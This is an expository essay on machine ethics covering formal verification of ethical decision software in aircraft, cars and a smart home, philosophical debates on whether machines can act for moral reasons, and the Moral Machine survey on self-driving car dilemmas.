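Software engineers have long used "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its stated requirements, whatever those are. Formal verification does this by mathematically proving that a model of the system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Neither formal verification nor Arnold and Scheutz's verification requires the other. A care robot with clearly written norms might meet Arnold and Scheutz's standard without any formal proof, and engineers could prove that a braking program never divides by zero, which has nothing to do with norms.

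A common method is model checking, in which a program searches every possible sequence of events in the model for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers can see exactly what went wrong. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) examines a robot component that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and selects the most ethical one. Earlier work had validated the component by experiment, and this paper takes first steps towards proving that it has particular properties.

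### Ranked principles for an unmanned aircraft

Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to the software that makes high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight the aircraft follows the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it might violate.

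Every principle has a rank, and violating a higher-ranked principle is worse. The software chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares their next most serious violations, and so on. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel, cannot find a safe landing site and has three options.

| Plan | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4), do not hit objects on the ground (3), keep the 500-foot rule (2), do not damage the aircraft itself (1) |
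| Land in a field with people in it | Do not hit people (5), keep the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4), keep the 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people has the worst violation, so the software rejects it. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road.

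Dennis and colleagues give one answer to Scheutz's problem of what a machine should do when every action is forbidden. They let an aircraft violate a principle, but only if it has no more ethical plan. An earlier system for military drones instead blocked any plan it classed as unethical.

They proved this for a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and fails to get out of the way. The unmanned aircraft first turns right, as the rules of the air require. If that fails, the planner offers three plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (φ₁, rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk and also breaks the 500-foot rule (φ₂, rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3). The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. Dennis and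 colleagues proved one property for each principle. For φ₃ it is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

where □ means "always from now on" and B means "the software believes", which is to say that the statement is in its store of information. In words, whenever the software believes that its chosen plan violates φ₃, it also believes that every plan it hasn't yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. Each proof covered 54 states of the model and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

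Together, the four properties are slightly weaker than the claim that the aircraft always makes the most ethical choice. After a failed left turn, an aircraft that made an emergency landing without first trying to return to base would satisfy all four, because both plans violate φ₄. But returning to base ranks higher, since landing also violates two other principles. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties could be added to establish that the aircraft always picks the best plan. Anyone who relies on such a proof still has to check exactly what it establishes.

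### What the proof takes for granted

The B in the formula matters because the properties concern what the software believes about its plans, and those beliefs come from sensors and from the planner's labels. In the prototype, the researchers wrote stand-in planners for each scenario. If a real planner labelled a crowded field as empty, the aircraft could land on the crowd without violating any of the proved properties. Charisi and colleagues likewise describe the software as relying on something outside it to identify which actions breach which principles. That outside part has to turn continuous sensor readings into a statement such as "there are people in this field", and the proof covers only what happens after that.

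The ranking also allows no degrees of violation. With the ranks in the table, the software would choose certain damage to a power station over a tiny risk to one person, and it would treat landing on one person and landing on fifty as equally bad. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the aircraft is in only one kind of situation at a time and that its designers know all the kinds in advance. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Scheutz's point about unforeseen situations, although the system handles plans its programmers never wrote.

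A proof that the software follows its ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is good. In another scenario from the same paper, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards an airport worker, or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the text, the manned aircraft has the highest rank and the unmanned one turns left. The program listing reverses the ranks, so if a higher number is worse, the software should continue towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, but software that faithfully followed either ranking could pass the same kind of proof. A person would still have to read the ranking to notice that it was dreadful.

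### The two cars

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a similar arrangement for cars, in which fast-reacting components handle immediate interaction with the surroundings and one central component makes the high-level decisions. If Car A and Car B work like this, an engineer can look for the braking rule in the central component.

Under Arnold and Scheutz's verification, a transparent design would let an outsider read Car B's rule and predict, without running the test, that the car will drive into someone two hundred metres from a crossing. Car A's rule is just as easy to read, but it contains no norm, so strictly speaking Car A does not meet their requirements. This hardly seems to matter for ordinary braking. It matters more in a case Scheutz describes, where a boy runs into the road after a ball and the only way to miss him is to hit a parked car with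 someone inside. An outsider can predict that Car A will brake and hit the boy, but the rule contains nothing about why that might be better or worse than hitting the parked car.

Formal verification could find the fault in Car B even if nobody suspected that crossings were involved. Suppose engineers try to prove this property:

□(the car detects a person in its path → the car brakes)

For Car B, the model checker would return a counterexample in which the car detects a person, the nearest crossing is 200 metres away and the car doesn't brake. But the checker can find this case only if the model includes the distance to the nearest crossing, which an engineer building the model by hand might leave out. Dennis and colleagues reduced this risk by running their checker on the decision-making program itself, though they still had to model the program's surroundings.

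For Car A the property holds. Now suppose that a man carries a mattress across the road and the car's software detects a mattress but no person. If Car A drives on, it hits him without violating the property, which covers only people the car detects. What everyone actually wants is

□(a person is in the car's path → the car brakes)

and to prove that, the engineers would have to assume that the car detects every person. If it detects 99.9% of them, it will miss ten in every 10,000. The proof can neither supply that percentage nor improve it, so someone has to go out and measure how well the car detects people.

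### Readable rules that go wrong

A transparent process can carry out a bad rule. People can easily read Car B's bad rule and predict what the car will do, and engineers could prove that the car follows the rule perfectly. Arnold and Scheutz can fairly answer that transparency lets people notice a bad rule in time. That is probably true of Car B, but people don't always notice bad rules in time.

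Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. They had programmed it to follow the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The programmers assigned a value of +10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating everyone therefore came to +9. But at night people needed the lights to see their way out. This made having the lights on a bad consequence that served as the means to a good one, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

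The software did exactly what the principle required, and the programmers could read every line of it, but they had not fully grasped what the principle implied. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system is not correct merely because the people it affects have read and approved its values, since many of those people would have missed the problem too. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of having the lights on, rather than as a means to the evacuation. The house would not have needed the lights in daylight, so a tester who ran fire drills only in the daytime would not have found the fault.

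Dennis and Fisher therefore separate two kinds of property. One kind concerns whether the software correctly implements its ethical theory. In an earlier project, they had a robot protect people from hazards by following Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Model checking showed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only if every other available task broke the first or second. This result did not show that the laws are good, and Dennis and Fisher mention the laws' "obvious shortcomings".

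The other kind of property concerns whether the rules are right, which is checked against scenarios where the correct action has already been identified. For the smart home, the property was that it always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. This can expose a bad rule because it comes from outside the rule. Someone decided, without first consulting the principle of double effect, that people should get out of a burning house. Checking the mechanism therefore requires an independent standard. Car B's rule likewise looks bad only to someone who already thinks that cars should stop for people everywhere.

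Dennis and Fisher don't claim that their systems are full moral agents. They conclude that the developer or the company that deploys the system is therefore responsible for making sure its reasoning is ethical, and so needs a way to check that reasoning. On this view, a person can agree with Estrada that alignment doesn't require a genuine moral agent and still insist on examining how the machine decides.

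### Machines with no written rule

All these methods work best when people have written the rule. A car that learned to brake from recordings may have no such rule, and whether engineers can extract one is a separate, difficult question. Dennis and Fisher think it may not currently be possible to formally verify ethics learned purely from data, which leaves less formal methods such as testing. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists verifying machine learning among its open problems, along with the size and complexity of realistic systems. If a system keeps learning after release, earlier checks can go out of date, so some checking would have to continue while it runs.

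Researchers have still proved some things about systems that make predictions from data. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao used a logic of obligation and time to check ethical requirements on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such requirements can concern how a system behaves over time, and a system might meet them without containing any norm that a reader could find. Formally verifying such a system would not provide the transparent reasoning that Arnold and Scheutz want.

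A strict supporter of verification could reject any learned system that makes moral choices. That would rule out a learned car even if it hit far fewer people than Car A, giving up a lot of safety for a readable rule. Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise in which a system learns its users' values but stores them as explicit rules, and checks itself against standard scenarios each time the rules change. In a car, engineers could leave perception and steering to learned components and use a short, readable set of rules for the final decision. They could prove that those rules never allow the car to continue towards a detected person when it could stop, but the car would still rely on its learned components to detect the man with the mattress.

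## The case that a moral choice needs the right reasons

Some philosophers think a machine does not make moral choices, because a moral act must be done for moral reasons and a machine has no reasons. They think this holds even if an engineer has read the machine's braking rule, approved of it and proved that the machine always follows it. In this demanding version of the mechanism standard, unlike Arnold and Scheutz's, the process matters even if everyone knows exactly what the machine will do.

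### The shopkeeper and the cash machine

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. Another shopkeeper might charge the same prices because cheating is wrong, and her honesty would have moral worth.

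Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* between doing a just act and acting justly. A just act is the kind a just person would do, but someone else can do it by luck or on instruction, much as a person who knows no grammar can produce a correct sentence. To act justly, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and choose it from a settled character. A man who returns money entrusted to him, but only out of fear, does a just act without meeting these conditions.

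Both philosophers criticize the men, but neither thinks the shopkeeper should have charged a different price or the frightened man should have kept the money.

Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that it is a mistake to call a cash machine honest for paying out the right amount. They compare this to a child calling a favourite doll good. Unlike a human donor, a cash machine cannot pay out from one motive rather than another, so they see no point in asking whether it acts from honesty or only does what honesty requires.

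On the view that a moral choice needs the right reasons, even a machine with explicit moral rules doesn't make moral choices. It can choose the means to a goal, but its designers chose the goal, and it cannot depart from its algorithm. On this view, a care robot with carefully written norms is no closer to acting justly than a cash machine is. The point about the algorithm is weaker than the point about goals, because human brains can't depart from the laws of physics either, and most people still think humans can be honest.

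### Symbols without meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment, the Chinese room, that is meant to show why a program could never supply what is missing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument goes roughly like this:

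1. A computer program handles symbols by their shape alone.
2. To understand something, one must know what the symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to know what they mean.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

If Searle is right, a care robot that receives the message "he has stopped taking his medicine" and alerts the family doesn't know what medicine is, so it can't alert them *because* the man might die. Giving it readable norms would not help, since it would follow them without understanding them either. Searle's argument applies to every program, whereas Ned Block's table of stored replies left open whether a machine with a better procedure could think.

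One reply is that Searle is only part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work entirely in his head and still understand nothing. Another reply is that the symbols would have meaning if the room had cameras and arms. Searle answered that a camera would only send in more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about both replies, but the second seems more plausible for a car than for a chatbot, because pedestrians cause the car's "pedestrian" signal, which makes the car brake.

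Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, makes a related argument about morality, though he builds it on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language:

1. An agent needs information about a situation, and about the norms that apply to it, in order to act morally.
2. Information is data with meaning.
3. Computers process data without grasping its meaning.
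4. So computers cannot act morally.

Stahl imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether this is wrong depends on whether a reckless skater was about to hit her, whether she asked him to do it, whether he wanted a lorry to run her over, and any number of other facts. He thinks no algorithm can determine in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they grew up among other people and learned from them, and a computer would probably need a body, emotions and a similar upbringing to do the same. He limits this conclusion to computers "in their current form".

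Stahl and Searle disagree about whether a machine's lack of understanding would show in its behaviour. Stahl thought it would, and predicted that computers would fail the Moral Turing Test for this reason. The man in Searle's room gives perfect answers to questions he doesn't understand. If such a man is possible, a machine could pass the test without acting morally in the sense of acting for moral reasons. Bohn's defence of the test may still hold for acting morally in some other sense.

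This is a problem for Stahl. If a lack of understanding shows in behaviour, today's chatbots are evidence against his argument, because they can usually list the missing facts in a case like the old lady's. If it doesn't show, his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to judge her case wrongly. Stahl foresaw part of this, since he thought that even if a computer passed the test, people would have to debate what that meant for its moral status.

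### Weapons that kill for no reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. Many critics of such weapons point to poor target recognition, which engineers may eventually fix, but these two objections are meant to hold however much the technology improves.

One objection concerns whether anyone can write moral judgement down. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) puts it in three steps:

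1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a set of rules is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. One example is the smart home that refused to evacuate its occupants at night. But Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine can learn from many sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. That reply has grown stronger since 2015, as more machines now learn this way.

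The other objection applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war ought to do it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as a belief or a desire, that treats some fact as counting in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it kills only people whom a good soldier would have killed.

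Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the rules of war and kills only people he is allowed to kill, but his conduct still seems badly wrong. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral considerations at all, which makes him more like a machine. They say armies can't screen out every sociopath, but a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would be harder to defend.

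Part of the unease about the racist surely comes from what he might do next. Readers are supposed to assume that he will never shoot a prisoner, but this is hard to keep believing. A machine with no reasons has no hatred that might lead it to shoot one. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses this difference against the objection. It points out that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons, and argues that a weapon incapable of acting for bad ones is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. If reasons are all that counts, only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon.

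*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, describes the objection as an argument that deploying these weapons is impermissible. Purves and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the lack of right reasons always counts against the weapon but that other considerations can outweigh it, such as the weapon making far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but does so 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50, so anyone who still prefers the soldier has to think that his reasons justify 150 more wrongful attacks.

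### Feeling and valuing

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent, and uses the answer to argue that algorithms are not moral agents either:

1. A moral agent is someone who can deserve praise or blame.
2. To deserve praise for a right act, an agent must do it for the reasons that make it right.
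3. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
4. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's difficulty is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, it is unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain would move for that reason. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she says the same is true of rocks, and she thinks anyone who believes algorithms are sentient should have to provide the evidence.

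Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that acting for moral reasons requires conscious experience. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard usually doesn't either. If beliefs and desires can exist without feelings, a machine could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. It would also know a good deal about pain without ever having felt it, including that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks such a machine could deserve praise, though some forms of praise, such as trying to make it happy, would be pointless. The claim is only that someone could in principle build a moral agent without consciousness, which does not imply that any current system is one.

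Véliz argues that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still unable to appreciate morality, because they lack the moral emotions. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality perfectly well but behave badly. The example can't settle the disagreement, because each of them can describe the same psychopath in a way that fits their own view.

The underlying disagreement between Véliz and Semler is about whether anything could matter to a being that has never felt anything. A person who wants a marker may feel nothing in wanting it, but they have cared about other things and been pleased or disappointed by them. Véliz can say that wanting the marker counts as a desire only because of that background. Semler can say that a desire is whatever works with beliefs to produce action, and that the background is how desires usually arise in people, not a requirement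 for having them.

### Which premises matter for a car

Even if Véliz is right and Car A, which brakes for anyone in its path, values nothing, it still stops for a woman who steps off the kerb, and she gets across. Kant would say that the stop has no moral worth, but he would say the same of the shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of self-interest, and people don't think that is a reason to close his shop.

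Some of the premises do matter to a regulator, and others matter only to someone who wants to praise or blame the car.

| Claim | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Machines do not grasp meaning | Moral agency; also release, if the lack leads to bad decisions |
| Nobody can codify moral judgement | Release of machines that rely on written rules, because some cases will defeat the rules |
| Machines cannot act for reasons | Moral agency and praise; also the acceptability of a choice, if acceptable choices require good reasons |
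| Machines feel nothing | Praise, blame and punishment |
| Instructions are only stand-ins for moral reasons | Release, because a stand-in may fail in a new situation |

Véliz also makes the last claim. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. But a nurse who vaccinates a child may make the child cry and still be right to vaccinate. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will be other cases nobody thought of. The robot's rule uses crying as a stand-in for suffering, and Car B similarly uses being near a crossing as a stand-in for being a person it might hit.

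This objection is serious, but it has little to do with feeling. A machine could use a very good stand-in or a poor one whether or not it feels anything. Testers can estimate how often a stand-in fails, at least in the situations they try, but they can't find out whether the car values anything, however many test drives they run.

Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and managers who are responsible will escape blame and grow careless. She calls punishing a robot mere staging, since something that doesn't value freedom loses nothing by being locked up. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would at least need to respond appropriately to blame. A robot could do this by correcting its behaviour, whether or not the blame hurt. Véliz's worry is a good reason to hold the company responsible for Car A,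 but not to keep the car off the road.

### Doing the right thing for bad reasons

The claim that machines cannot act for reasons would matter much more if an act were permissible only when the agent had good reasons for it. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that whether someone may do something usually depends on the considerations for and against it, not on which of them she acted on. Her reasons affect what he calls the meaning of the act, which includes what it reveals about her attitude to other people, and therefore how much they should blame her.

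Suppose a patient will die without an operation, and the only available surgeon cares about nothing except the fee. She should still operate. If she had to find a better motive first, the patient might die before she found one. Her patients can still think less of her when they learn why she did it.

Scanlon accepted that a person's reasons sometimes affect whether an act is permissible. Reasons can help predict what someone will do next, which is one argument for keeping a racist out of the army. The value of some acts, such as apologies, also depends on their motive, and faking that motive is a kind of deception. A nephew who visits his aunt for her money deceives her in this way, and a care robot that tells a lonely man it has been worrying about him might deceive him too. A self-driving car that stops at a crossing doesn't give the pedestrian the impression that it cares about him.

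Many philosophers disagree with Scanlon. The principle of double effect allows some harms that an agent foresees but forbids the same harms if the agent intends them, and the just war tradition that Purves and colleagues draw on has long required a right intention. If that tradition is correct, a decision to kill may be permissible only if it is made for a good reason. This requirement would be much harder to extend to ordinary driving, where hitting someone isn't the goal.

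### How much the requirement forbids

If no machine has reasons, a strict requirement of right reasons also rules out machines that hardly anyone objects to. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It makes a life-and-death choice for no reason of its own, and patients are glad to have it.

A defender of the requirement could say that the defibrillator doesn't really choose, because it carries out a decision its designers made for good reasons. But the engineers who wrote Car A's braking rule also had good reasons, so Car A would pass too. The requirement would then apply only to machines that make choices their designers did not make for them. That smaller group may include learned systems, and it includes the weapons that Purves and colleagues have in mind, whose decisions even their creators might not understand.

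The results can be strange even for that group. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers develop a mine that can recognise soldiers and spares everyone else. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies to the new mine but not the old one, because only the new one chooses whom to kill. They add that its ability to spare civilians would be a moral improvement, which is plainly right. But it is odd that a mine should acquire a moral defect by gaining that ability.

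They hoped their objections would not also condemn driverless cars, but conceded that this might be unavoidable. A car that has to hit one of two people would choose between them without acting for any reason, just as the weapon does. If that counts against the car but can be outweighed by other considerations, a regulator needs to know how many lives saved would outweigh it, and the objection doesn't supply a number. Anyone who thinks machines need not be moral agents will give the objection no weight.

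### Beavers's worry

Beavers worries that well-behaved machines might damage people's idea of morality. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, he says something similar happened to the idea of thinking. People now regard thinking as a kind of computation, which machines can do as well as humans, and have separated it from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. If engineers can produce good conduct without conscience or intention, people may likewise decide (wrongly, in his view) that an inner life was never essential to ethics.

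The conclusion Beavers fears would not follow from the engineering. A crane lifts a ton without effort, but people still have to strain to lift a piano. Similarly, a car may not need a conscience to stop for pedestrians, but a human driver who lost hers would probably drive worse. However, he worries about what people will come to believe, and people also believe things that don't follow. His own example is mildly reassuring, because he calls his phone smart but does not think it is wise.

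## The case for judging behaviour by something other than human choices

A pedestrian can be glad that a self-driving car stopped without supposing that the car values anything or asking whether most drivers would have stopped too. She judges the car by what it did, without using human choices as the standard. A tester could do the same. Even in a town where every driver passes within ten centimetres of cyclists, he could require self-driving cars to leave a metre and a half. He would have to measure the gap, but he would not need to study local drivers or have access to the cars' software.

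The reason to judge behaviour is that it helps or hurts other people. Tired or hurried drivers are a poor standard, but developers could instead match people's considered judgements by asking them in advance, when they are calm, what a car ought to do. Researchers have asked millions of people this question.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers launched an online game called the Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories had made in the game. Each picture showed a self-driving car that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

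Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. Twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men versus women, young versus old, fit versus unfit, high versus low social status, more people versus fewer, and humans versus pets. The thirteenth was entirely random. The game also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each factor mattered by averaging over the others.

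Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Because the car always spares one group and kills the other, this implies that users spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Users had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When Awad and colleagues ranked single characters, a baby in a pushchair came first, and a criminal came below a dog.

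Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted statistical models to about 12.5 million of the decisions, all of them about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. The best model, a neural network, predicted 77% of the choices kept back for testing. A model that gave every person and animal equal weight predicted 57%. Much of the remaining 23% is probably disagreement between people looking at the same picture, which no model could predict from the picture alone. In one dilemma, for example, a dog was crossing legally and a male doctor illegally, and 31% of the answers saved the dog. So even a car that matched the survey as closely as possible would often do what a particular respondent had rejected.

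The answers also varied between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters.

| Cluster | Examples | How its answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young |
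| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit |

A car that followed local opinion would have to change its priorities when it crossed the border from Strasbourg into Germany. Users in countries with more economic inequality also more strongly preferred to spare characters of high status. Tuning cars to local answers would therefore make them most likely to hit poor people in the most unequal countries.

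The differences are mostly in the strength of a preference, not its direction. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) also found the same overall pattern everywhere, with considerable variation in its strength, across 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice in places where they have to be careful not to alienate their existing friends and partners.

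About 2.3 million people played the Moral Machine, all of them visitors to its website. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women, and most users were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. But when Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the order of the preferences barely changed, so a representative poll might well also favour sparing a dog over a criminal.

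A more serious limitation for anyone who wants to program a car is that the game told users with certainty who would die and which characters were doctors or criminals. Real cars have to work with probabilities, and their cameras cannot detect whether someone has a criminal record.

### The car people want other people to buy

Users of the Moral Machine did not have to use a car that behaved as they had chosen. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans in six online surveys what they would buy as well as what they approved of.

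In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. So the number of lives mattered to people, and they did not simply favour pedestrians.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to think the car should sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. But their median rating of how likely they were to buy such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

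Economists call this a social dilemma. Each buyer is safest in a car that protects its passengers while other people's cars minimise deaths, but if every buyer reasons this way, nobody buys a car that minimises deaths. Governments often solve such problems with laws that make everyone do the same thing, as with compulsory vaccination, but participants didn't like that idea either. In the last survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

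Bonnefon and colleagues paid their participants 25 cents each, and none of them was actually buying a car. They also warn that the answers reflect opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last. But it would be surprising if people were less protective of their families when buying a real car.

People may also want different things from machines than from each other. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, compared moral judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more if it did not. The difference isn't obviously a mistake, since a human who has to kill a stranger may be horrified in a way that a robot isn't.

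This makes it hard to say which human choices a car should match. A driver who swerves to save himself makes a different choice when he fills in a survey about cars, and he may make others when he buys a car or votes on a law. A developer can't match all of these, and has to decide between them on some ground other than what humans choose.

### Whether a survey can show what is right

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that it is a mistake to test machines on moral dilemmas at all. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of problems with a way to score the answers. For example, to test whether a program can recognise animals in photographs, people first label the cats, and the program scores a point for each cat it finds. Some researchers use the Moral Machine survey in the same way, with the majority's answer as the label. Several of the survey's creators also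 helped propose a system that would make ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

LaCroix objects that philosophers did not invent dilemmas for this purpose. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in an article about abortion. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but most would not push a man in front of it, even though that would also kill one and save five. The comparison is useful because it makes people look for a reason for the difference. Foot suggested that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them.

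The objection goes roughly like this:

1. A benchmark needs right answers to score against.
2. A moral dilemma has no right answer, by design.
3. People's answers to a dilemma show only what those people think.
4. So a machine that scores well has shown that it agrees with people, not that it acts ethically.

LaCroix's second premise is too strong for the Moral Machine, because many of its pictures are not really dilemmas. If a car must hit either a cat or five people, it should hit the cat, and a test could reasonably include that question. But the answer is right because people matter more than cats, and a tester could have written it down without surveying people in 233 countries. The survey would be most useful for the hard cases, where the premise is much more plausible.

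Some philosophers think there are no moral facts beyond what people accept. On that view, a survey is as close as anyone can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix grants this, but replies that researchers often believe they are measuring what is ethical when they are measuring opinion. This is a fair objection to mislabelling, but it does not apply to a developer who says openly that her car does what most people want. Her critics have to argue that what most people want can be wrong.

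Gonzalo Génova and colleagues argue that a machine's behaviour should be judged by something other than human choices. According to Wright's (2022) summary of their paper in *A Lesson From AI*, ethics cannot consist in copying the majority, and a developer who programs a car from the survey risks a tyranny of the majority. A biased algorithm is bad even if it harms only a few people. The survey's answers may also reflect local customs, and turning a custom into a rule would require further reasons.

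Homeless people, for example, are a small minority, and they were probably not well represented among young graduates with a good internet connection. The survey's users preferred sparing executives to sparing homeless people. A larger sample would make the estimate of this preference more precise without making it fairer to homeless people.

The philosopher John Harris attacked the survey in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He thought that its supporters were trying to get from public opinion to a licence to kill, in roughly these steps:

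1. Researchers find out what the public would prefer a car to do.
2. Manufacturers program cars to do it, and point out that the public accepts this.
3. Public acceptance makes the programmed choice morally permissible.
4. So the car may kill the people whom the public would rather lose.

The third step is the weak one. People can give up some of their own protection, as boxers do, but a man crossing the road does not give up his because strangers ranked him below a dog. However, it is not clear that Awad and colleagues take that step. They write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers need not let cars favour children. Harris's argument works better against the proposal to decide by aggregating votes.

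### Why public opinion might matter anyway

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason for asking the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if other people disliked the answer and refused to use the cars. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that cars should not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, and think a government that adopts this rule should be ready to explain it, though they don't say the rule is wrong.

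Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and a law requiring them to sacrifice passengers when that saves more people would prevent another five a year. If buyers disliked the law so much that the cars arrived a year later, the law would take 200 years to make up for the delay. Bonnefon and colleagues also raise the possibility that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents.

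This is a good argument for considering opinion when deciding what to require by law. It doesn't show that the popular choice is right, and it gives far more weight to the opinions of buyers, who are inside the car, than to those of the pedestrian in front of it. In an author's manuscript of the survey paper, Awad and colleagues add that preferences may change once cars have killed people whose names are widely known. If so, a car programmed to match public preferences in 2018 might soon no longer match them.

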